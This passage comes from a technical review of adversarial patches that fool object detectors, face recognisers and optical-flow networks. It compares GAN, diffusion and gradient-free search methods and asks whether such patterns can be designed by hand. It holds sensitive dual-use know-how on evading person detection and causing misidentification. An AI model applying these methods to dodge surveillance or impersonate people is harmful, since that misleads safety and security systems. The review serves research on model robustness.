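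The GAN patches still lowered mAP far more than plain grey, white or random-noise patches, which left it at roughly 60% to 79%. They also beat UPC, an earlier attack that optimises pixels while limiting how far they may move from a natural image. UPC left mAP at 48.62% or higher on every detector. The GAN search was therefore an advance among attacks designed to look natural, but it was weaker than unrestricted pixel optimisation. This is expected when the attacker can use gradients, because pixel optimisation can in principle produce any picture that BigGAN can, and a vast number that BigGAN cannot.

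How much weaker the attack becomes also depends on what the generator draws. A peacock optimised against YOLOv4-tiny left mAP at 25.16%, nearly three times the figure for the dog. The researchers then switched to StyleGAN2, another GAN, trained on anime characters, and its three patches left mAP between 34.34% and 40.24% on the same detector. They describe these results as effective, but an attacker who required an anime face would lose much of the advantage over a blank patch.

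### Trouble with transformations

The patches in the main comparison faced the camera squarely, with no simulated distortion. Hu and colleagues then tried expectation over transformation with six kinds of distortion. The table lists YOLOv4-tiny's mAP when each distortion was present in the test.

| Distortion in the test | Patch trained without it | Patch trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation in the plane of the image | 13.42% | 10.16% |
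| Shifts in position | 30.15% | 31.63% |
| Creases | 12.77% | 15.03% |
| Rotation out of the plane | 26.25% | 27.77% |
| Partial covering | 34.92% | 37.25% |
| Blur | 12.92% | 15.07% |
| All of these | 63.37% | 60.44% |

Training worked as intended for only one of the six distortions. With all six present, the specially trained patch left mAP at 60.44%, about the same as a blank white patch in the undistorted test. Hu and colleagues suggest that the GAN's latent space may be too limited to contain a patch that withstands every distortion.

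The search also seems to have missed better patches in the generator's latent space. In the researchers' own results for five of the distortions, the patch trained without the distortion did better than the patch trained with it, although both came from the same generator. Differences between the training and test photographs could explain some of that gap. The researchers also report that blur and partial covering often made the training unstable and the patches unrealistic.

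An earlier search, described by Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020), had found transformations more helpful. It used a pretrained GAN that generates company logos. The researchers wanted the opposite kind of error, a false detection, in which the detector would identify a traffic sign where a person would see an unfamiliar logo.

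To keep the logos natural, Kotuliak and colleagues added a penalty on the latent vector as a whole:

$$\log\frac{1}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the numbers in the vector and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The penalty is zero when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, as in the distribution used for training. Doubling every number in such a vector raises the penalty to about 0.81. When the team left the penalty out, the logos were visibly worse. Unlike a hard limit on each coordinate, this penalty allows one number to be far from 0 if the others keep the mean near 0 and the standard deviation near 1.

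A search succeeded if the detector reported the chosen type of sign with high confidence five times in a row within 2,000 rounds. The success rate was 67% and 76% against two versions of Faster R-CNN, but only 5% against SSD MobileNet, a faster, less accurate detector. Random changes in position, size, brightness and smoothing raised the success rate by 10%, but made the finished logos only slightly more robust. The researchers suspect that the logos were already robust because they consist of large, clearly separated areas of solid colour. Traffic signs have a similar style, which may have made the task easier than hiding a person from a detector with a picture of a dog.

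The team also printed nine logos on ordinary paper and photographed each from six positions. The detectors often reported a traffic sign with 99% confidence, though less reliably at the two most awkward positions. They never reported a traffic sign when shown two ordinary logos.

### Searching without gradients

Both searches need the detector's weights. Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, removed that requirement with an evolution strategy, which estimates the gradient by trial and error. In each round, the computer makes up to 110 slightly different copies of the current latent vector by adding random numbers. BigGAN turns each copy into a patch, and the detector's outputs show how well each patch works. The estimated gradient is

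$$\tilde{\nabla}_z L = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i\, \epsilon_i$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the random vector used to make copy $i$, $L_i$ is the loss of the resulting patch, $n$ is the number of copies and $\sigma$ sets how far the copies spread. Vectors that led to a high loss dominate the sum, so a step in the direction opposite to the sum tends to reduce the loss.

Lapid and colleagues kept each latent number between −10 and 10. The patches still tended to become abstract, so the researchers added a term from an ordinary image classifier that rewards resemblance to a chosen category. The table below gives their best result against each detector, scored by the detector's average precision for people.

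| Attack | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 72.4% | 95.4% |
| Evolution strategy on the GAN's latent vector | 23.2% | 16.3% | 28.6% | 37.2% | 57.3% |
| Random search on the GAN's latent vector | 68.2% | 67.1% | 53.5% | 61.9% | 87.0% |
| Evolution strategy on pixels | 77.7% | 77.9% | 71.8% | 67.2% | 87.7% |
| GAN search by Hu and colleagues (white-box) | 16.9% | 14.5% | 36.1% | 35.9% | 86.6% |
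| Pixel optimisation by Thys and colleagues (white-box) | 8.4% | 11.3% | 25.6% | 43.7% | 85.9% |

The small latent space reduces the number of trials needed to estimate a gradient. The researchers calculate that a full estimate takes two trials per coordinate, or 240 for a latent vector of 120 numbers. They put the equivalent pixel space at 196,608 values, so one estimate there would take 393,216 trials, more than three times the 110,000 they allowed for a whole attack. An evolution strategy on pixels therefore achieved very little. Random search on the latent vector did not do well either, so the attack needs both the generator and a reasonably good search method.

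The strongest rival black-box method, which changes small squares of pixels, left precision between 41.6% and 82.2%. Lapid and colleagues' attack beat it on every detector, although they chose their best result from eight settings and ran the rival with its default ones. They also claim to have beaten both white-box attacks on YOLOv5s and SSD, but their table shows that they beat only one on each, the GAN search on YOLOv5s and pixel optimisation on SSD. Their attack's large lead on DETR may be due more to the weakness of the white-box attacks, which also ran with their default settings and barely affected that detector.

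Although the attack is called "black-box", it still needs the detector's confidence scores, which a system that returned only an alarm or an image with boxes would not supply. The 110,000 figure is the number of trial patches, so the number of images sent to the detector would be higher if each trial used several photographs. All the tests were digital.

### Natural-looking patches without a generator

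If the latent space is too small, one remedy is to go back to pixels and find another way to keep the patch natural. *DAP* describes a search that starts from random pixels and reduces

$$L_{total} = L_{det} + 4\, L_{sim} + 0.5\, L_{tv}$$

The new term, $L_{sim}$, penalizes differences between the patch and an ordinary picture chosen by the attacker, though the search can still change any pixel. *AdvART* (Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues, 2023) used the same idea with works of art. It measured similarity by the cosine between the two images, treating each as a long list of numbers. The resulting patch scored 0.95 for similarity to the original artwork on a common scale of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, and reduced the mAP of YOLOv4-tiny to 8.81%.

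Both papers attribute the GAN patch's weakness under transformations to the GAN's limited latent space. In the most dramatic evidence, simulated creases in clothing raised the mAP on YOLOv3-tiny from 10.02% to 69.20% for the GAN patch, and from 6.54% to 15.44% for the patch in *DAP*. But only the *DAP* patch had been trained with creases. In the earlier test by Hu and colleagues, which used a different detector, creases raised the score of a GAN patch trained without them only from 8.67% to 12.77%, so the effect seems to depend heavily on how the creases are simulated.

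*DAP* includes a fairer comparison on YOLOv3. The GAN search scored an mAP of 52.07% when trained with noise, rotation and creases, while the pixel method's patch scored 37.70% with creases. The pixel method's advantage is still substantial, but the comparison may understate what the GAN method can do, because the repeated GAN search scored 47.57% even without transformations, well above the 34.93% originally published.

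### Diffusion models

A diffusion model, another kind of image generator, learns to remove noise from pictures. It makes a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing it in steps. Many diffusion models also accept a written description, which gives the attacker a wider choice of subject than a GAN trained on fixed categories.

*Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) uses a modified version of Stable Diffusion, a widely available diffusion model. The search starts from a picture the model generates from a description such as "dog". In each round, the computer adds noise to the picture, about halfway to pure noise, and the model removes it in three steps guided by the same description. The computer then pastes the cleaned picture onto photographs of people as a patch, measures the detector's response and adjusts the patch to weaken that response. The added noise varies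 the picture between rounds, so the search has more directions to try, while the description pulls the result back towards a recognisable dog.

Lin and colleagues also tested generated pictures before optimisation. Averaged over nine detectors, mAP was 66.21% with a picture straight from the diffusion model, not much lower than the 72.78% with random noise. A patch optimised against YOLOv4-tiny reduced the average to 38.35%. Most of the drop in mAP therefore came from the search against a detector, and the generator mainly determined what the patch looked like.

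On the same nine detectors, a GAN patch trained on YOLOv4-tiny averaged 36.99%, slightly better than the diffusion patch, and pixel optimisation averaged 19.86%. The diffusion method beat the GAN only when it trained one patch against all nine detectors, averaging 32.35%. These results do not support the paper's claim that its patches attack more strongly across models. Its claim about appearance has better support, since people judged the diffusion patches natural 69% of the time, against 14% for the GAN patches.

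Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, trained their own diffusion model on about 5,000 pictures of cats. They searched for the mean and spread of its starting noise, with a penalty like the one used for the logos. They say they abandoned GANs because the training is unstable and the generator may produce only a few kinds of image. Unstable training matters less to an attacker who downloads a finished generator, but lack of variety could still be a handicap because it leaves fewer images to search.

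The next table compares the methods. Each figure is a detector's mAP on the INRIA photographs with a patch made for that detector, except for the pixel-optimised patch, which was trained only on YOLOv2.

| Detector | Pixel optimisation | GAN (Hu and colleagues) | *DAP* | AdvART (Guesmi and colleagues) | Diffusion (Lin and colleagues) | Diffusion (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
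| YOLOv2 | 2.13% | 12.06% | 19.51% | 20.8% | 11.62% | 11.73% |
| YOLOv3 | 22.51% | 34.93% | 32.63% | 15.82% | 28.53% | 31.96% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.74% | 10.02% | 6.54% | 34.93% | 8.31% | 13.36% or 13.76% |
| YOLOv4 | 12.89% | 22.63% | 24.65% | 17.7% | 14.47% | 26.34% or 19.34% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 3.25% | 8.67% | 16.98% | 8.81% | 8.45% | 15.48% |

The double entries appear because Chen and colleagues report different figures in two of their tables. The AdvART result for YOLOv3-tiny, 34.93%, is best ignored because it looks like a copying error. The paper tested that patch on four detectors, and the four scores are the same as those Hu and colleagues published for their YOLOv3 patch, but in a different order.

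Lin and colleagues' patches beat the GAN on all five detectors, though by less than two points on three of them. The other methods win on some detectors and lose on others. Small differences mean little, because most of these papers took the GAN's scores from the original publication and tested their own patches under different conditions. AdvART's patches, for instance, were trained with transformations, unlike the GAN patches. Patch size also matters. Shrinking the patch from 0.6 to 0.5 of the scale of the person's box raises the mAP for *DAP* on YOLOv3-tiny from 6.54% to 15.44%, which puts *DAP* behind the GAN.

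### Which methods researchers now use

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows growing interest in diffusion models, but researchers still use GANs. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks that use diffusion, lists four that target object detectors. One of them, BadPatch, is designed to preserve a style the attacker has chosen. The list shows that the approach is established, but not that it has replaced the alternatives, since the survey is devoted to diffusion.

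Researchers usually choose diffusion for the quality of its pictures. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) makes patches with both a GAN and a pretrained diffusion model, and cites the "exceptionally high image quality" of diffusion models as the reason for using one. This agrees with the 2023 comparisons, where diffusion was clearly ahead in appearance but much less certainly ahead in strength.

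GANs keep an advantage when the attacker has no gradients. Lapid and colleagues chose a GAN because its latent vector is short and it produces images quickly, which matters in a search that needs 110,000 trials. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) also searches a GAN's latent space without gradients, but for whole images that a classifier gets wrong. Some researchers still train new generators for patches, such as the conditional GAN in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025).

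A latent search does not always weaken an attack. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses the part of Stable Diffusion that converts images to and from a compact code. It searches for changes to that code and reports higher success rates than searching pixels directly, with better transfer to other models. The changes it finds are smooth and spread over large areas, whereas pixel searches often produce fine-grained noise. However, the method makes only limited changes to existing digital images. A printed patch can use any colours and shapes within its borders, so restricting it to natural pictures weakens its attack more.

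## What "cannot be designed by hand" means and the reasons given for it

Nearly all the adversarial patterns described so far came from a computer that could measure or calculate the target model's response, and many people conclude that nobody could have drawn them unaided. In August 2026 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert made this claim about a shirt he had made to hide its wearer from person detectors. He had found the shirt's pattern by trial and error with a second AI system. PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human* reports his explanation that people have no intuition for a machine's blind spots and that "you cannot design against machine perception by eye".

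Weckert's claim is about prediction: a person looking at two designs cannot tell which of them the detector will miss. People who say that a pattern "cannot be designed by hand" may also mean one of three other things:

- **Search.** A person who can test designs on the model still could not find one that works in a reasonable time.
- **Combined requirements.** A person might find a pattern that works, but not one that also survives printing and passes for an ordinary design.
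- **Copying.** A person could not reproduce a pattern even after a computer had found it.

The claim about copying is easy to reject, because a finished pattern is only a picture, and anyone with the file can print it. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) published ten optimised patches in *ImageNet-Patch* so that other researchers could paste them onto photographs without repeating the optimisation. They tested the same ten on 127 image classifiers. A freehand painting of a patch would contain errors, and how many it could contain and still work would probably depend on how much distortion the optimisation had allowed for.

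Weckert also told his interviewer that he thinks the shirt works because its saturated colours provoke a strong response in the detector's early layers and its overlapping shapes break up the outline of the body. If he is right, a person could use this as a design rule. However, he gave the explanation after the search had found the pattern, and the article mentions no test of it. One could test it by asking people to predict which new designs will work before running a detector on them.

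The argument that people cannot make these patterns usually rests on four premises:

1. A pattern's effect depends on the model's internal weights, which people cannot read.
2. Models use features of an image that people do not notice.
3. There are too many possible patterns to try.
4. Most patterns that would work cannot be printed accurately or do not look natural.

### Weights that nobody can read

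In 2019, Sharif and colleagues used printed spectacles to attack face-recognition networks. One was based on a model with about 269 million weights, and the compact alternative had 3.74 million. Nobody could read through either set of weights and work out which spectacle frames would cause an error.

That is true, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because black-box attackers don't need the model's weights. Lapid's team hid people from detectors using only the detectors' confidence scores.

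Reading a model's weights doesn't always bring understanding either. The linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on handwritten 3s and 7s has only one weight per pixel. A person could work out its most damaging perturbation by hand, by copying the sign of each weight, and still not see what the pattern had to do with either digit. A deep network has no fixed set of signs to copy, because the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the others, so someone has to recalculate the gradient for each image.

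People therefore can't calculate a pattern by hand, because they can't read the model's weights, but they might still design one from a general idea of what models respond to. That depends on whether models and people respond to the same things.

### Features that people do not notice

The best-known evidence that they differ comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it is. Suppose there are two classes, with the label $y$ equal to 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. After scaling the feature so that its average is zero, they call it useful if it tends to agree with the label:

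$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

A useful feature is also robust if it still agrees with the label, on average, after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

Suppose the first average is 0.3 for some faint texture, and tiny changes to the pixels can lower it to −0.2. The texture helps identify a dog in an ordinary photograph, but an attacker can turn it into evidence for a cat. Ilyas and colleagues call such features non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that helps it classify images, with no preference for features such as ears or a tail.

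To show that networks use these features, the researchers built a training set that looks to people like nearly unchanged photographs with the wrong labels. For each photograph, they picked another class at random, added a small perturbation that made a standard classifier output that class, and changed the label to match. A new network trained on this set did well on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. The visible objects could have taught it very little, since the researchers chose the new labels without regard to them, so the perturbations must have contained information that is also useful for classifying real photographs.

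In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built images that kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial examples. When they built the images from a standard network's features instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that several groups, some sceptical at first, published commentaries on these results and ended up replicating and extending much of the work. The paper does not settle why people miss the features. Human eyesight may not be sharp enough, or people may be unable to grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image.

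Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some do not exploit non-robust features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, emphasise superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary images, but an attacker can activate many unrelated features at once so that their small side effects add up on a chosen target. That could explain why a perturbation looks like noise to a person, since its parts are related only by their overlap with the target inside the network.

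Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training on adversarial examples reduced the superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) tries to combine the two accounts. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition.

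This supports Weckert's claim most strongly for subtle perturbations. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on which changes the attacker may make, and Ilyas and colleagues allowed only very small ones. A printed patch is plainly visible, and it has to work despite the effects of printing, distance and blur, so it cannot depend on details that a slight disturbance would destroy. People may be able to see some of the features that make it work.

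### Can people guess what the model sees?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this by showing people adversarial images and asking which label a machine had given each one. The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that a well-known classifier had identified as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Participants chose between the classifier's label and one taken at random from the other images. They picked the classifier's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

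Seven more experiments varied the task and the images. Some images were photographs with a small patch in the corner, covering about 2% of the picture. Others were computer renderings of 3D objects, made adversarial with the method used to create a turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle. In every experiment, more than 80% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Zhou and Firestone also point out that the sticker that made a classifier label a banana a "toaster" looks quite like a toaster.

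They propose the "knowable noise" conjecture, which is that attacks with visible patterns that keep working across conditions and models will tend to produce images that people think resemble the intended class. The conjecture assumes that the target model recognises objects about as well as people do. Printed patterns are meant to be visible and robust, so the conjecture would apply to many of them.

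In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. They objected mainly to counting how many participants beat chance. Participants chose from 48 labels for each of 48 images, and those who matched the machine on two or more images counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it once. By this method, about 45% of participants guessing at random would appear to agree. The table gives the average share of images on which people chose the machine's label.

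| Images | Number of choices | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, with a random wrong label | 2 | 74.18% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, with the machine's second choice | 2 | 61.59% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, guessing the machine's label | 48 | 10.12% | 2.08% |
| Abstract patterns, naming the image directly | 48 | 9.96% | 2.08% |
| Images resembling television static | 8 | 28.97% | 12.5% |
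| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16% | 11.11% |
| Photographs with a small patch | 2 | 73.49% | 50% |
| Adversarial 3D objects | 2 | 59.55% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues argue that people were eliminating unlikely labels by using simple clues such as colour. To test this, they took ten of the abstract patterns and offered wrong labels that shared the same clues. One pattern, which the classifier had labelled a volcano, contained a bright orange curve, so the wrong labels were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People's agreement with the classifier fell from 49.8% with random wrong labels to 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%. The classifier had chosen from 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence.

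The choice of image also mattered. When the researchers used the least convincing of several adversarial images for each class, people agreed with the machine less often than chance, although the machine was just as confident. The researchers also generated new images that looked like static, and people did no better than chance on any of them. In a final test using patterns that fooled at least nine of ten networks, people beat chance when the wrong labels were random, but did slightly worse than chance when the labels shared visible clues. This counts against a strong form of the knowable-noise conjecture, since a pattern can fool many models without giving people enough information to name its target.

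The reply does little to weaken the best evidence for printed patterns, because Dujmović and colleagues did not retest small patches or 3D objects using more difficult labels. The original 73% agreement for patches is well above chance, but it may also depend on how easy the wrong labels were to rule out.

People may also share some of the sensitivity that makes networks vulnerable. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that people are influenced by perturbations they might dismiss as harmless image defects. Earlier work had found a similar effect when pictures appeared for about 70 milliseconds. According to Dujmović and colleagues, that effect lowered human accuracy by less than ten percentage points, while the networks made confident errors.

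Guessing a label is still much easier than designing a pattern, because a participant only has to pick from a short list after seeing the image, which a designer would have to produce. For instance, people can see a toaster in the toaster sticker, but an ordinary picture of a toaster was far less effective at fooling the classifier.

### How hard is the search?

The number of possible patterns is enormous. Each patch made by Pintor and colleagues is 50 pixels square and contains 7,500 colour values with 256 possible settings each, so the number of possible patches has more than 18,000 digits. But the size of the search matters less when the result of each attempt can be used to improve the next. The optimisation needed only about 300,000 gradient calculations per patch, from 5,000 rounds that each used 20 photographs and three networks.

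A simple linear model makes the point clearer. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples with a weighted sum, and the numbers here are chosen for illustration. Suppose a model computes the score

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} w_i x_i$$

from 10,000 inputs. Every weight $w_i$ has a size of 0.01, but some are positive and others negative, and the designer doesn't know which. The designer may raise or lower each input by 0.1 and wants to increase the score as much as possible.

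Each change moves the score up or down by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If every change matches the sign of its weight, the movements add up and the score rises by 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If the designer chooses the signs at random, most of the movements cancel. The score then typically moves by only √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1, and is as likely to fall as to rise.

Getting slightly more than half of the signs right would be very valuable. With 60% correct, 6,000 changes help and 4,000 hurt, so the score rises by 2. But the probability of guessing at least 60% correctly is tiny. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far random results stray from their average, gives

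$$P(\text{at least 60\% correct}) \leq e^{-2 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.1^2} = e^{-200}$$

which is less than one chance in $10^{86}$. Blind guessing is hopeless.

If the designer can see the score, they can find the sign of a weight by raising its input by 0.1 and checking whether the score rises or falls by 0.001. They then restore that input and test the next. After about 10,000 queries they know every sign and can make the best possible pattern. At one query a minute, a person could do this in about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks, though a computer would be far quicker.

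The designer lacks feedback, which has to be fairly precise. If the model's output were only "person" or "no person", most of these single changes would have no visible effect. The difficulty also depends on how much the score has to rise. If 0.2 were enough, about one random pattern in 44 would work.

An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues suggests that random changes are a poor substitute for calculated ones in real networks too. They trained one network on adversarial images and another on images with random changes of the same maximum size. The network trained on adversarial images misclassified 17.9% of new ones. The network trained on random changes misclassified 86.2%, only slightly better than the 89.4% for a network with neither kind of training.

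But the linear model is misleading in other ways. In a deep network, the effects of separate changes do not simply add up. A change that helps at first may hurt once other pixels have changed, so the search has to keep measuring the effects of changes as it goes. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a penalty based on the linear worst case overestimates the damage an attacker can do to a deep network. *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks* lists other possible causes of adversarial examples, including sharply curved boundaries between classes.

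The example also treats every input as unrelated to its neighbours, which makes hand design look harder than it may be. If the 10,000 weights instead formed 100 known blocks, with all the weights in a block sharing the same sign, the designer would need only 100 queries. Even without any feedback, a designer guessing the signs would have about a 3% chance of getting at least 60 of the 100 blocks right. Real networks do not divide into such clean blocks, but they do respond to edges, colours and large shapes, and a pattern has to be fairly coarse to survive printing and photography. A person choosing broad shapes therefore has far fewer options to search than one choosing individual pixels.

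Visible patches are also not bound by the limit on how far each input may change, and they cover part of the object. For both reasons, an undesigned patch has more effect than one would expect from the linear example.

### Plain paper and ordinary spectacles

The controls in the dog-patch experiments by Hu and colleagues are the clearest measurements of undesigned patches. The table gives the mAP with each kind of patch. Without a patch, the mAP is 100%.

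| Patch | Lowest mAP on any detector | Highest | Average over six detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 61.54% | 74.17% | 67.9% |
| White | 59.66% | 74.93% | 68.1% |
| Random noise | 73.00% | 78.91% | 75.5% |
| Pixel-optimised by Thys and colleagues | 2.13% | 39.41% | 14.8% |

A blank rectangle lowers the score by about a third, so a person can have some effect without knowing anything about the detector. The plain patches also did better than random noise, so noise is not the best an uninformed designer can do. But they did much worse than the optimised patch. Designs that people made on purpose, such as striped patches and doodles, are a fairer test of human skill than blank paper.

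Causing one particular error is much harder. Before attacking their face recognisers, Sharif and colleagues tested whether ordinary spectacles would fool them. They used a GAN trained to draw frames without any information from a recogniser, and digitally added its designs to photographs. A network trained to recognise ten people misidentified the wearer as a randomly chosen target in 0.79% of attempts. For a similar network trained to recognise 143 people, the rate was below 0.01%.

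Dodging, which counts any misidentification as a success, was easier. The same frames achieved it 7.81% of the time on the smaller network and 26.87% on the larger one. The researchers suspected that some people had never worn glasses in the training photographs, so they added pictures of people wearing generated frames. Dodging then succeeded at most 4.60% of the time. The compact OpenFace networks remained more vulnerable, with dodging rates of about 14% and 22% even after this extra training, but impersonation still succeeded in less than 2% of attempts.

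The difference arises partly because more outcomes count as a dodge than as an impersonation. On the smaller network, which has ten people, any of nine wrong names counts as a dodge, but only one counts as an impersonation. If the errors had been spread evenly across the other nine people, a 7.81% dodging rate would have produced an impersonation rate of about 0.87%, close to the measured 0.79%. The frames evidently caused occasional errors, with no tendency towards the chosen target.

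The claim that people cannot design these patterns is therefore much stronger for impersonation than for dodging or hiding. Pintor and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested their patches on classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. The patches still lowered accuracy but almost never made the classifiers output the attacker's chosen class.

### Printing well and looking ordinary

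Even if a designer finds a pattern that fools the model, it may attract attention or contain colours that a printer cannot reproduce. In Sharif and colleagues' trials with printed spectacles, each one-unit rise in the frames' non-printability score cut the odds of success to about a third, after allowing for factors such as head position and lighting.

They also tried several ways of making the frames look ordinary before settling on a GAN. In one, a program started with frames in a single solid colour and gradually changed that colour until the recogniser made an error, while holding one or more of the colour's components fixed. In another, an evolutionary algorithm worked with a kind of network that produces symmetrical or repeating patterns. These methods had limited success or failed completely, both at fooling the recogniser and at producing frames that looked like real spectacles. One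 reason was that real frames are not necessarily symmetrical.

These failures do not prove that people cannot design adversarial spectacles, because nobody drew these frames. The researchers wrote the rules, and a computer searched for a design that followed them. The researchers failed to express "looks like ordinary spectacles" as a simple rule. A professional designer can make ordinary-looking spectacles without such a rule, and would normally choose colours that can be printed.

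A human designer can easily make a pattern that prints well and looks natural, but has difficulty making one that fools the model. Pixel optimisation is better at fooling the model than at producing natural-looking, printable patterns. When Sharif and colleagues kept each colour value close to its starting point to make their eyeglass frames less conspicuous, impersonation rarely worked. When they allowed changes of up to 47% of the full range, it succeeded in 78% to 100% of digital attempts, depending on the network, but people could still tell the frames from real designs.

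A GAN helps with this last problem, so naturalness is the only part of the four premises that gives it a special role. Diffusion models or similarity penalties can fill that role too. The unreadable weights, the unnoticed features and the size of the search make a pattern produced by pixel optimisation just as hard to draw by hand, and a pretrained GAN reduces the size of the search.

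## Patterns that people have designed or drawn by hand

People have made several working adversarial patterns by hand. The clearest example is a disc of black and white stripes. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox drew it to confuse networks that estimate motion, without using optimisation (*What Causes Optical Flow Networks to be Vulnerable to Physical Adversarial Attacks*, 2021).

### Stripes that match in too many places

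Optical flow is the movement of each point in a scene from one video frame to the next. An optical-flow network takes two frames and estimates how far each pixel moved horizontally and vertically. Its accuracy is usually measured by end-point error, the average distance in pixels between each point's predicted and actual positions in the second frame.

In 2019, Ranjan and colleagues optimised patches that caused large errors in optical flow networks, even far from the patch. They suspected that the cause was the encoder-decoder design, in which a network compresses the image and then expands it again. Schrodi and colleagues found that this design could not be the root cause. An optimised patch raised the error of FlowNetS, a plain encoder-decoder, only from 14.33 to 17.35 pixels, but raised the error of a related network, FlowNetC, from 11.50 to 52.66 pixels.

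FlowNetC has an extra part, called a correlation layer, that compares the surroundings of a point in the first frame with those of nearby points in the second. A strong similarity suggests where the point has moved. To test whether this layer was responsible, the researchers replaced its output during an attack with output recorded for a patch of random noise. The error fell from 25.95 to 12.67 pixels. When they instead replaced the signals that bypass the layer, the error stayed high, at 28.36 pixels.

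The optimised patches contained repeating shapes, and stripes are the simplest case. If each stripe is two pixels wide, the pattern repeats every four pixels. A point on one stripe then looks the same as points four, eight or twelve pixels to the side, and as every point above or below it on its own stripe. The correlation layer therefore gives strong matches for many displacements, and later layers spread the resulting errors into the surrounding image.

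A viewer who sees moving stripes through a small opening cannot tell which way they are really moving, which vision scientists call the aperture problem. In FlowNetC, the equivalent of the opening is the area that can influence one comparison. This area is 31 pixels square, so it fits entirely inside a patch 102 pixels wide. In two newer networks, RAFT and PWC-Net, the areas are 106 and 631 pixels square and usually include some of the ordinary scene.

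Schrodi and colleagues therefore drew a disc of vertical stripes, each two pixels wide, and pasted it into both frames in the same place. The table gives the end-point error in pixels for discs and optimised patches 102 pixels across, about 2% of the image. "Worst position" means the most damaging place in each image.

| Network | No patch | Striped disc, median position | Striped disc, worst position | Optimised patch, worst position |
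|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 23.41 | 46.12 | 52.66 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 12.08 | 21.63 | 12.40 |
| FlowNetS | 14.33 | 14.64 | 20.10 | 17.35 |
| SPyNet | 24.26 | 23.28 | 27.46 | 27.47 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 12.02 | 16.87 | 18.08 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 5.49 | 8.69 | 8.48 |

On FlowNetC, the disc did nearly as much damage as the optimised patch, and it doubled the error even in a median position. On FlowNet2 and FlowNetS it did more, so the optimisation had evidently failed to find stronger patterns that a person could draw. On networks other than FlowNetC, though, most of the harm depended on finding the worst position, which Schrodi and colleagues consider hard to exploit in a physical attack. Some median-position errors are lower than the error with no patch because the researchers counted the correct motion inside the disc as zero, and several networks estimated the motion there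 correctly.

The researchers also varied the disc to see which properties affected FlowNetC. The worst-case error rose exponentially with the contrast between the stripes. Other pairs of colours also worked, although some did less damage than black and white. The stripes had to be thin, and vertical or horizontal stripes did more harm than diagonal ones. The need for thin stripes could be a problem for a printed disc, because their width in the image changes with distance from the camera. All the tests of the striped disc were digital.

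Schrodi and colleagues designed the stripes without a computer search, but they had already measured the network's internal signals and seen what the optimised patches looked like, which let them predict that a repeating pattern would work. For FlowNetC at least, their result refutes both the claim that people cannot foresee what will mislead a model and the claim that they cannot find a working pattern by testing.

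The researchers used the same explanation to repair FlowNetC. They added layers that widened its opening to 103 pixels and trained it with a newer procedure. The repaired network had an error of 9.95 pixels without a patch and 13.08 with the striped disc in the worst position. Across versions with openings of different sizes, a wider opening generally made the network harder to mislead.

### Stripes and distance

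A stereo camera solves a similar matching problem. It takes two pictures from slightly different positions, and software finds each point of the left picture in the right one. The nearer the point, the further it shifts between the pictures:

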